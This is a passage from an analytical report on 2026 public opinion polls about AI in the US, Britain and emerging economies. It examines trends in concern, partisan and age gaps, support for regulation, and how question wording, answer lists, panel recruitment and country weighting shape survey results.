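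Pew also surveyed Americans in June, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the results with those of earlier surveys that asked the same question. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
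| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| *All adults* | *37%* | *52%* | *51%* | *50%* | *52%* |

Overall concern was 38% in 2022, jumped in 2023, and has barely changed since. But between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park discuss the rise but not the fall, which is nearly as large.

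Public First's American sample was probably too small to show whether young people's views had changed more than older people's. Pew's results suggest that they had. If about 400 of Pew's respondents were under 30 each year, the margin of error on a change would be around 7 points for a random sample, and somewhat more after weighting. The 8-point rise since 2025 is close to that margin, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is well beyond it.

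Age differences also depended on the question. In Annenberg's June and July wave, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But in Pew's June survey, the oldest group was the most concerned. Many older people apparently feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to damage the country.

### Fears about work

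The clearest trend in American opinion before September is in workers' concern about their own jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked employed adults three times how concerned they are that AI "may make your job obsolete". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Nearly half of the workers in the latest poll were not concerned at all.

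In February and March, Annenberg asked a broader question, about losing a job or having hours reduced because of AI. It found that 29% of adults were worried, or about 41% of those with a job. Annenberg's figure is higher than Quinnipiac's, probably because it includes people who worry about losing hours but not their jobs.

The polls differ on which age group is most pessimistic about the wider job market. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May and found that most Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were less likely to expect this. Pew found the reverse in June, when 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs. On balance, the evidence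 favours Pew's finding, especially as the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs had risen by 12 points since 2024.

### Did the September warnings change American opinion?

YouGov surveyed Americans for *The Economist* between 18 and 21 September, soon after the warnings. The registered-voter edition of the results (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) covers 1,401 people. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov's account of the poll, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". If the three groups were about equal in size, the overall figure would be roughly 42%.

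A change between two random samples of 1,401 has to be larger than about 4 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, and weighting raises the threshold a little. A rise that YouGov describes as quick was probably larger than that, and the timing makes a rise believable, but its size is much less certain. YouGov's earlier results on AI can't serve as a baseline if they come from different questions. In mid-February, for instance, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, and in early March YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, while 16% expected positive ones. Neither figure measures how serious people thought the risks were, since a person could distrust a chatbot's answers without considering AI a great danger.

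A question about the speed of AI development makes a better comparison, because pollsters asked versions of it before and after September. In February, about two-thirds of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. In a poll between 9 and 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI development was too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. In October the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

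A majority had held this view since at least February, so the October result doesn't show a shift in opinion. The apparent rise from two-thirds in February to 71% in May may come from differences in the answers offered. Nearly a fifth of respondents to Pew's February poll weren't sure, while the three answers in YouGov's May poll add up to 100%. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, roughly three-quarters said "too fast", slightly more than in YouGov's poll.

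Concern about AI therefore probably rose in the United States in September, but there is little evidence that the rise lasted. A poll taken within days of dramatic news measures people's first reactions. To find out whether those reactions lasted, YouGov would need to ask again in a quieter month how serious people think the risks are, using the same wording and the same kind of sample.

### How far the parties differ

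The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the September poll is too large to be sampling error, but results from July suggest that AI is not a partisan issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of Independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue".

The difference in wording is enough to explain the contrast, though the parties' views may have diverged over the summer. Nearly everyone will agree that a new technology is "somewhat" risky, but people who are only mildly wary are less likely to call the risks "very serious" than people who are alarmed, and Democrats are more likely to be alarmed. People can think AI is moving too fast without being greatly alarmed, and YouGov found a gap of only nine points on that question in May, with 77% of Democrats and 68%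 of Republicans agreeing.

In Annenberg's June and July wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. The gap was wider on employment, where 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected a negative impact. Although Republicans were somewhat less worried than Democrats, only 22% of them expected AI to be good for the country.

### Worry that doesn't reach the ballot

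Many American voters worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine *The Argument* conducted between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else, so the belief made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

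People who gave this answer may still care about extinction. Some may expect it centuries from now or think that no politician can prevent it, and others probably answered without much conviction. The number also depends on the question. When YouGov asked Americans in March whether they were concerned that a technology of any kind would cause the end of the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. People can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely.

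The 6% in *The Argument*'s poll is also far below the third of people who put AI among their top concerns in Public First's survey at about the same time. Public First covered 15 countries and asked about the next five years, whereas *The Argument* let American voters choose only two issues. Gallup's open-ended question produced an even lower figure in July.

For an issue to change votes, people have to care about it and believe that the parties would handle it differently. Early in the summer, most voters didn't care enough about AI to meet the first condition. Even if the September warnings had doubled the 6%, nearly nine in ten would still have left AI out of their top two issues when they voted in the November midterm elections. The Economist/YouGov poll asked voters how confident they were in President Trump's handling of AI, so pollsters were treating it as a political subject by then.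 But every American poll described here took place before election day, and none shows that AI changed anyone's vote. These figures make a large national effect unlikely.

Data centres are a more plausible way for AI to have influenced individual races. In Annenberg's second wave, 44% of adults strongly opposed new ones in their area. A candidate for a county board could win on that issue where a developer wanted to build, even though it would hardly show up in national lists of important problems.

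### Support for regulation

Annenberg asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The 68% was 2.5 points higher than in February and March, a change within sampling error. Support for more regulation was strong in every group that Annenberg reports. Those who said "too little" included 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans, 74% of adults under 30 and 63% of the heaviest AI users.

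Many Americans wanted more AI regulation but did not trust their government to provide it. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In Annenberg's survey at about the same time, 65% said there was too little regulation, so if both surveys are right, at least 32% of Americans held both opinions. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so leaving regulation to industry would not satisfy many of them either.

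Some of this is opinion about who is in power. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans without confidence in government regulation fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while the same share among Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026. Democrats who say that the government has done too little may partly be judging the Trump administration, and a change of president could shift the answers even if AI and the law stayed the same.

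Americans agree less about who should write the rules. In February and March, 52% of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, but a third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership (57% to 47%), even though they had less confidence in the federal government at the time.

### When regulation has a price

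Respondents can say that the government has done too little without considering what the country might give up, because Annenberg's question doesn't mention any tradeoff. Opponents of regulation most often warn of losing ground to China. When Public First raised that concern in 2025, Americans were torn about slowing AI down.

Annenberg's results suggest that this argument may have limited appeal. Only 5% of its respondents in February and March expected AI to have a positive impact on US competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. People who don't expect AI to give the US an advantage over China have little to lose from restraint. But "negative" could mean that AI will make the rivalry more dangerous, which is a reason for restraint, or that China will win, which some people would take as a reason to go faster.

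Medical research was the only one of Annenberg's 13 areas in which more people expected AI to have a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. Privacy was at the other end, with 6% positive and 69% negative. Most Americans would presumably accept slower AI if it meant fewer intrusive products, but many of the 68% might reconsider if it delayed a cancer treatment.

The data-centre question comes closest to a real trade-off, because it places the burden of AI in the respondent's own neighbourhood. Only 14% supported new construction there. But the question doesn't mention the tax revenue or jobs that a developer would promise the community in return.

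In a 2024 poll, Public First asked people in Britain to choose between developing AI responsibly while countries such as China took the lead and staying at the frontier. The responsible option won by only four points, a much narrower margin than caution usually gets when the question mentions no downside.

### British concern was rising before September

Britain has a good official measure of public opinion before the warnings. In the June survey by the ONS (2026), 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. The 13-point rise since August 2024 is far larger than sampling error in surveys of this size, but it could have come at any time in those 22 months because the ONS didn't ask the question in between.

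The share of British people who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. Over the whole period, the share who agreed fell only from 38% to 36%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%. Most of the new sceptics therefore seem to have had no firm view before.

A small part of the change may come from the ONS's definition of AI, which added self-driving vehicles to its examples after August 2024. People who dislike the idea of driverless cars might rate the risks higher, but one example is unlikely to account for all 13 points.

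Young people in Britain are more hopeful than older people about what AI will do for them, but the ONS found no differences between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits. Among women, 42% saw more risks, compared with 34% of men. Nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. Older people were warier of AI in most respects, but 29% of those aged 70 and over were willing to trust it with medical diagnosis and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of those under 30.

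In the week of the September warnings, YouGov reported that *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. That is probably true, but the warnings can't explain all of the increase, because British worry had already been growing for at least a year. The poll was also taken when reactions to the news were likely to be strongest.

Other British polls that autumn pointed in the same direction but measured different things. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) previewed a survey about technology in general, and since Ipsos already had the data in September, it may well have done the interviews before the warnings. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants, but people can dislike a company for its tax bill or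 its owner and still think its product harmless. YouGov's October article on AI use described concerns that centred on privacy and trust, which are much older worries than the ones behind the September warnings.

### AI and the list of British issues

If the warnings had made AI a leading national issue, autumn surveys of such issues should have shown it. Between 7 October and 1 November, the ONS asked 3,520 adults, "What do you think are important issues facing the UK today?" Respondents could give any number of answers, so they could include AI without leaving out another issue, such as the cost of living. The table compares the results with June's.

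| Important issue facing the UK | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 88% | 90% |
| The NHS | 78% | 79% |
| The economy | 70% | 71% |
| Crime | 61% | 56% |
| Immigration | 59% | 59% |
| Employment | 54% | 51% |
| Artificial intelligence | Not among the issues named | Not among the issues named |

Neither bulletin mentions AI, although the October one includes industrial action, at 10%. The bulletins don't report every answer on the list, so AI might have scored low or might not have been an option. When the ONS first added industrial action in December 2022, 44% of people chose it.

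The share of people naming employment as a national problem, which may partly reflect fear of AI, didn't rise noticeably after the September warnings either. The ONS describes it as relatively stable since November 2025.

Every month, Ipsos asks British adults by telephone to name the most important issue facing Britain and then any others. It sorts the replies into categories, much as Gallup does. *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) covers 1,003 adults. AI was not among the 11 leading issues, which ranged from immigration at 43% to three issues tied at 11%.

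The leading issues in Britain were still familiar ones after the warnings. Concern about immigration stood at 44% in September, according to Ipsos' *Immigration still seen as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026). In October, immigration was at 40%, the economy at 31% and inflation at 30%, according to Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026). Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026) reports that a month later inflation had risen seven points and immigration had fallen three, leaving both at about 37%. The rise in concern about inflation was the big change in British priorities that autumn, and it was larger than sampling error would normally produce between two samples of about 1,000.

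## How wording, answer lists and samples change the result

In the summer of 2026, fewer than half a percent of Americans mentioned computers or technology when Gallup asked about the country's problems. In *The Argument*'s poll, 6% of American voters put AI in their top two issues, and in Public First's 15 countries just over a third of people put it among their top concerns. Differences in opinion explain only part of that range, and much of the rest comes from how the pollsters asked. Researchers can measure such effects by giving two versions of a question to random halves of one sample. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviewed a large body of this work, including studies of question length and answer order.

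### The same question with and without a list

In an experiment reported in *Science* in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. A second group heard the same question followed by four problems that people rarely mention, but could still name something else. The four were the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. About 2% of the first group named one of these problems, compared with 60% of the second. For schools alone, the figures were about 1% and 32%.

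Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. Hardly more than 1% of people named the invention of the computer without being prompted. When it was one of five items on a list, about 30% chose it, more than chose the Second World War.

The computer example is probably a better guide to answers about AI than the schools example. Few people in 1987 would have denied that computers mattered, but a question about great events made people think of wars and assassinations. Similarly, a question about national problems may make people think of prices and politicians, even if they believe AI will bring more change than either. A list reminds people of what they might overlook, but it also gives those with no particular worry something to choose.

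The Pew Research Center ran a similar experiment after the American presidential election of 2008, asking voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. Pew Research Center gives these results:

| Issue | Open-ended | Closed list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
| The war in Iraq | 5% | 10% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% |
| Terrorism | 6% | 8% |
| Energy policy | Under 0.5% | 6% |
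| Something else | 43% | 8% |
| Don't know | 7% | 2% |

All five listed issues gained, and nearly all of the gain came from people who would otherwise have said something else. They could have rejected the list, but few did. If Public First's list included AI but left out a common worry, some people who would have named that worry would have chosen AI instead.

The list in Pew's experiment also included energy, which ranked below AI in Public First's survey. Energy rose from almost nothing to 6% with the list, so a list raises the figures for other issues too. AI's rank therefore depends less on whether there is a list than on which issues gain most from it, and no experiment on AI has measured that.

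The open-ended version also has critics, who suspect that people name whatever was on the news that morning. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested this with an experiment and concluded that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns. AI's absence from such answers is therefore evidence that it was not at the front of people's minds. But few issues are volunteered often. During the Iraq war, Kathy Frankovic, CBS News's director of surveys, wrote that for months the war had been the only issue that at least 10% of Americans volunteered.

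The results of open-ended questions also depend on how the pollster sorts the answers. In a poll for Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research asked 2,000 American registered voters to name the most important political issue. The poll ran from 15 to 18 June, the week in which Politico covered Public First's survey. About a third named the economy. Politics came second with 12%, while foreign policy had 7%, Iran 5% and war 3%. If RMG had combined those last three, the resulting category would have come second with 15%. AI had no category of its own, and only 6% of answers were classed as "other". At most 6% of these voters can therefore have named AI, unless RMG counted fears about AI and jobs as answers about the economy.

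A pollster who writes a closed list makes the same kind of decision in advance. If the list splits money worries into inflation, unemployment, taxes and housing, each may score below AI, even though far more people worry about money than about AI.

### How many picks from how many issues

If everyone picks *k* issues at random from a list of *m*, about *k*/*m* of respondents will pick each issue. With three picks from ten issues, that is 30%.

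The average score on the list is still *k*/*m* when people don't choose at random, as long as everyone uses all their picks. A higher score for one issue therefore lowers the combined score of the others. The table shows the average for lists of different lengths.

| Issues on the list | Two picks | Three picks | Five picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 13% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 25% |

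Coverage of Public First's survey doesn't give the number of concerns respondents could pick or the number listed, so it's unclear whether AI's share of just over a third was high. If everyone picked five concerns from ten, the average share would be 50%, well above AI's. If everyone picked three from 20, it would be 15%, less than half of AI's. In *What Worries the World*, Ipsos allows three picks from 18 topics, so the average can't exceed 17%, and inflation's 32% in June was nearly twice that. AI's share would be similarly high on a list like Ipsos's.

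The Office for National Statistics doesn't limit how many issues people can choose, so its percentages aren't capped in the same way. The six leading issues in its June survey add up to 410%, so the average British adult chose at least four. ONS (2025) found much the same pattern the previous August, when 82% of adults chose the NHS. In a survey like that, a third of adults can easily choose an issue even if it is nobody's main worry.

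The number of issues each person can pick can also change the ranking. In a group of 100 voters, 30 might consider immigration the biggest issue while the other 70 don't care about it. Nobody considers AI the biggest issue, but 50 people rank it second or third. Immigration beats AI 30 to 0 if each voter picks one issue, but AI wins 50 to 30 if each picks three. Public First's use of the plural "concerns" favours issues that many people care about but few put first, and AI may well be one of them.

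Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,012 likely American voters chose the biggest issue from a list of 16, then the second biggest. It gives the two sets of answers separately as well as combined, so readers can see which issues depend on second choices. With two choices per voter, the average combined score would be 12.5%, or a little less if some voters were unsure.

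### What people had just been asked

Earlier questions can put a subject in people's minds. In December 2008, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% when the Bush question didn't come first.

Public First's survey also asked which technologies had transformed the world, which country led in AI and whose AI models people trusted. The published accounts don't say whether these questions came before the list of concerns for the next five years. If they did, people would have been more likely to pick AI from the list. An effect as large as the one Pew found would turn a true figure of 24% into 34%, though it could be much smaller, since feelings about Bush in 2008 were unusually strong. Pollsters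 often ask general questions first to avoid this problem, and if the list of concerns came first, the effect would be zero.

An earlier question can also affect an answer by offering a contrast. In 2003 Pew found that 45% of Americans favoured legal agreements for same-sex couples if it had just asked them about same-sex marriage, compared with 37% if it had not. Legal agreements apparently seemed more acceptable when contrasted with marriage. Asking first about a ban on AI research could similarly raise support for a pause in AI development.

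Mentioning a policy's possible harms can also change people's answers. Early in 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When Pew added to the question that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, only 43% did. Support for a pause in AI development could be just as sensitive to mentions of its downsides.

Pollsters can guard against order effects by varying the question order at random and comparing the groups. In June 2026, The Economist/YouGov showed 51% of respondents a grid of detailed questions about a deal with Iran before asking for their overall opinion, and did the reverse for the other 49%. But randomising doesn't remove the effect from the combined figure. If AI scores 40% after other AI questions and 30% before them, an even split gives 35%, which doesn't reflect the views of either people who have been thinking about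 AI or people who haven't.

The order of the issues also matters. People tend to favour items near the top of a list when they read it on a screen, and items near the end when they hear it over the telephone. Puck's pollster put its 16 issues in a random order for each voter, which spreads that advantage evenly among them.

### What a margin of error covers

For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a particular answer, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the one-third share that gave AI as an answer in Public First's survey, this formula gives ±2.7 points in a single country with about 1,200 respondents and ±0.7 points for all 18,000.

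The margin of error is larger for comparisons between countries, at about 3.8 points for the difference between two countries. With 15 countries, at least one is also more likely to stand out by chance. Even if exactly a third of people in every country were concerned about AI, the highest and lowest of the 15 results would typically be nearly five points apart.

These margins apply to a random sample of the whole population. Weighting makes them larger. In the imaginary town where the pollster reached too few young people, the 1,000 weighted interviews are only as precise as 640 unweighted ones. Verian (2026) recruits its British panel at random but still weighted its January survey about AI, counting 46 men aged 18 to 24 as 77.

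The next table compares the margins of error that four pollsters reported with what the formula gives for a share of 50%, where the margin is largest.

| Survey, 2026 | Sample | Reported margin | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, likely US voters | 1,012 | ±3.7 | ±3.1 |
| Ipsos for Reuters, US adults | 1,262 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 |
| Talbot Mills Research, Australian adults | 2,010 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 |
| Pew, US adults, June | 3,488 | ±1.8 | ±1.7 |

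The margin of error in Talbot Mills Research's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) is the most doubtful of the four, because the report applies the formula for a random sample to an online survey that filled quotas for age, gender and region. The margin Ipsos (2026) reports also matches that formula, but it has a clearer meaning because Ipsos recruits people to its KnowledgePanel at random.

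Members of an opt-in panel selected themselves, so the formula's assumption fails. A pollster can still calculate how much results would vary across repeated samples from the same panel, but the formula doesn't measure how far the panel differs from the country. If panel members are five points more interested in AI than the public, a survey of 120,000 will be about five points too high, just like a survey of 1,200, even though its reported margin of error will be smaller.

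Gallup is more careful than most pollsters about what its margins of error cover. Gallup (2026) includes the effects of weighting and warns that "question wording and practical difficulties in conducting surveys" can introduce further error. The wording and the answer list could easily shift AI's one-third share by ten times the ±0.7 margin of error.

### People an online panel doesn't reach

In Nigeria, India and Indonesia, many adults are rarely or never online, so an online panel can't recruit them. River sampling, which recruits people through online advertisements, brings in more kinds of internet user but still misses anyone who never sees the advertisement. Ipsos (2026) again used it alongside panels for a 2025 survey that Google commissioned in 21 countries.

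The people an online survey misses differ from those it reaches in how much they have heard about AI. In Pew's face-to-face interviews in 2025, 43% of Indonesians had heard nothing about AI, and an online survey will include few of them.

Suppose that 40% of Indonesians who have heard of AI would pick it as a top concern, along with 5% of those who haven't. An online survey that reached only the first group would report 40%, even if the true figure for all adults were 25%. Online panels in poorer countries therefore probably exaggerate public concern about AI.

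Online surveys probably overstate optimism about AI as well, since the people easiest to recruit online are also the ones Poushter and colleagues found most enthusiastic about it. In a country like Indonesia, an online survey is likely to overstate AI's rank as a concern and understate how many people dislike it. Both errors can occur together because someone can pay a lot of attention to AI and be optimistic about it.

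Weighting by education only partly corrects an unrepresentative sample. A graduate in Lagos on a survey panel can represent other graduates there, but a farmer with little schooling on the same panel is unlike most farmers. The global study from Melbourne Business School found that people in emerging economies were more positive about AI even after controlling for age and education. This is good evidence that education doesn't fully explain the difference, but the controls compare only people who took part in the survey.

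Which people a survey reaches within a country may matter more than which countries it covers. In the 29-country study by Bautista and colleagues, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robot surgery. The rest was among people in the same country. Some of that variation will come from careless answering, which no choice of sample can remove, but a panel drawn from one part of a divided population can still give results far from the national average.

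### Combining countries can change the ranking

Which issue comes first can depend on whether countries are weighted equally or by population. Suppose country A has 90 million people, country B has 10 million, and a pollster interviews 1,000 people in each.

| | AI | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Country A (90 million) | 20% | 10% |
| Country B (10 million) | 45% | 60% |
| *Each country counts equally* | *32.5%* | *35%* |
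| *Each person counts equally* | *22.5%* | *15%* |

A headline could correctly put immigration ahead of AI "globally" using the first average, or AI ahead using the second.

In Ipsos's July 2026 results for the 13 countries that Public First also covers, inflation led unemployment by 33% to 31% when each country counted equally. Weighting the same results by population gives roughly 36% for unemployment and 27% for inflation, and lowers immigration from 18% to about 10%. India causes most of the change, because half the people in the 13 countries live there.

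Population weights seem fairer because they treat an Indian and a Singaporean alike, but half the total would then depend on about 1,200 interviews in India, where an online panel is among the least representative. Even with perfect random samples, population weights would nearly double the margin of error on Public First's 15-country figure, from ±0.7 to about ±1.3 points. Equal weights make the result less dependent on any one country's sample, but it then describes a typical country rather than a typical person.

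GZERO Media writes that just over a third of "respondents" ranked AI among their top concerns. Taken literally, this means that Public First pooled the interviews from all the countries. If the national samples were about the same size, pooling gives nearly the same result as weighting each country equally.

### The case for keeping a flawed question

Pollsters know about these problems but argue that an imperfect question is still useful if they keep asking it the same way. If an answer list and a panel together make AI's score eight points too high in both 2026 and 2027, the measured change between the two years will still be accurate.

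Ipsos reported that worry about inflation in Japan reached 36% in April 2026, its highest level in ten years. A different list of answers might have produced 25% or 45%, but would probably have shown the same rise. According to Ipsos, the 30-country average for inflation rose by four points in April, in the early weeks of the war in Iran, and then levelled off. That is a believable response to an oil shock, even if the list has faults.

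Public First follows the same practice. *New Polling on Defence* (Kakkad, 2026) repeated questions from an earlier poll "to allow for comparisons over time", and the firm did the same with its better-or-worse questions about AI. Public First interviewed 1,007 Americans for one of its 2024 polls on AI, described in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US* (2024). With samples of about that size, the margin of error on a change in the net score is around 7 points. The American score for society fell by twice that between 2024 and 2026, so chance is a poor explanation, and a constant bias in the panel would not explain the fall either.

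The published results include no earlier figure for AI on the concerns question, so they can't show whether the current figure of a third is an increase, even if the method stayed the same.

Keeping a survey's method fixed is also difficult. Panel members leave and firms replace them, and "AI" brought different things to mind in 2022 and 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) leaves out some countries' earlier results because the sample design or population coverage has changed. It puts some 2023 results from India in a separate table because the share of people who gave no answer was too different.

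The argument is weaker for comparisons between countries. Using one questionnaire everywhere removes differences in the answer list and the number of picks, if the translations match, but it doesn't make the panels equally representative. If the panel in Japan overstates hope about AI by two points and the panel in Nigeria overstates it by 15, the gap between the countries will be 13 points too wide every year the survey is repeated in the same way.

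## Why Asia, Latin America and Africa are more hopeful about AI

Unrepresentative online panels could explain part of the gap in hope between emerging economies and rich Western ones, but not all of it, since telephone polls have found a gap too. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) also reports the gap in the first Ipsos wave, which predates ChatGPT.

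Hope about AI seems to be older in Asia than in Latin America. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* reports on an Oxford analysis of the 2019 World Risk Poll, which asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In East Asia 11% said it would mostly harm them, as did 25% in South-East Asia, compared with 43% in Europe, 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The hope Latin Americans express in recent polls must either have grown since 2019 or depend on the question asked.

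### Two surveys, by telephone and online

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the University of Melbourne each surveyed attitudes to AI between November 2024 and January 2025. UNDP's *A matter of choice* lists 21 countries, with 1,000 to 1,034 respondents in each. Interviewers telephoned people in 19 countries, while respondents in Germany and the United States answered online. The 21 countries hold 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). They include places that pollsters seldom cover, such as Comoros, Fiji and Kyrgyzstan, but Brazil is the only Latin American country among the 21.

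The Star's *Study* reports that more than six in ten people in the developing countries trusted AI systems to serve the best interests of society. The share was 83% in China, and trust was lower in the United States, Germany, Australia and Greece. The interview method can't fully explain the difference, because people in China, Australia and Greece all answered by telephone.

The Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each. The consulting firm KPMG helped to fund it. The study used the International Monetary Fund's classification, which counts 17 of the countries as emerging economies and 30 as advanced.

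| Share of respondents who | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| use AI regularly and on purpose | 80% | 58% |
| have had some AI training | 50% | 32% |
| say they know about AI | 64% | 46% |
| say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |

Six emerging economies stood out for their enthusiasm about AI: India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Emerging economies aren't always poor, and the Emirates are richer per person than Greece or Portugal, which both count as advanced.

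### More to gain

People in poorer countries may hope for more from AI because it could give them things they lack. A chatbot that gives medical advice could be the only source of it in a village without a doctor, while in Toronto it may replace a nurse on a telephone line. Melbourne Business School suggests that the pattern "may be due to the greater relative benefits and opportunities" of AI in emerging economies, which might make people keen to use it to speed up economic progress. UNDP offered no explanation for its own results.

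UNDP's figures modestly support this idea. UNDP sorts countries into four levels of human development, based on income, schooling and life expectancy. In countries at the low and medium levels, 70% of respondents expected AI to make them more productive, according to IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development*. Gulf News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor* gives 64% for all respondents, only six percentage points lower.

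Expected access to services through AI may not differ much either. Conceição, who directs the UNDP office behind the survey, reports in *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?* (2025) that about two-thirds of people outside the most developed countries expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. Gulf News reports 66% for all respondents. If both figures are right, people in the most developed countries were about as likely to expect to use AI in these ways.

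Brazil doesn't fit this explanation well. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Brazilians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% in 2022 to 44% in 2024, while the share who were worried rose from half to 75%. Brazil's need for doctors, teachers and economic growth can't have changed nearly as much in two years.

The argument is also somewhat circular. Expecting AI to improve productivity or healthcare is a large part of being hopeful about it, so saying that hopeful countries expect more benefits doesn't explain much.

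### Younger populations

Nigeria and India have much younger populations than Germany or Japan, and within most countries younger adults think better of AI. But the differences between age groups are too small to account for the differences between countries.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives net trust scores for ChatGPT in 28 countries up to April 2026, based on Morning Consult polls that ask people whether they trust brands to do the right thing. Averaged across countries, the score was 40.3 among people aged 30 to 44 and 26.6 among those aged 65 and over. The gap between Nigeria (80.4) and the United States (18.0) was more than four times as wide as the gap between these age groups. Even Americans aged 30 to 44, the most trusting age group in the country, had a score of only 26.3.

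Younger populations explain very little of the gap, because the countries also differ among people of similar ages. Indians scored above 70 in every age group, while Canadians scored no higher than 10.1 in any. Nigerians aged 65 and over scored 72.1, compared with 12.9 for Americans aged 18 to 29, although elderly Nigerians who answer online surveys are not typical of their age group.

### More use and training

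People who use AI may find it helpful and stop fearing it, and training may speed this up. The Melbourne figures are consistent with this explanation, since people in emerging economies reported both more use and more training. Laughlin also shows that Japanese trust in ChatGPT rose along with use, which grew by about 15.5 points in the year to April 2026.

However, people in emerging economies probably do not use AI more. Stanford HAI reports that adoption across whole populations rises with GDP per person, the opposite of the Melbourne result. In UNDP's mostly telephone survey, only 20% of people had recently used AI for work, health or education, compared with 80% in Melbourne's. UNDP's question was narrower, but the gap is large enough to suggest that online panels in emerging economies greatly overrepresent AI users.

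Changes in opinion over time also count against this explanation. The Melbourne team had surveyed 17 of its countries in late 2022. By the end of 2024, the share of employees in those countries using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, but trust in AI had fallen in most of them and worry had grown. Workplace adoption rose most in Australia, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, all among the least hopeful countries.

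### Fewer office jobs at risk

Generative AI mostly does office work, so a farmer or a street trader has less reason to fear it than an accountant. Pew found that people in middle-income countries were less likely to expect job losses, which fits this idea. Stanford HAI reports that 33% of Americans expected AI to improve their own job, compared with an average of 40% across countries.

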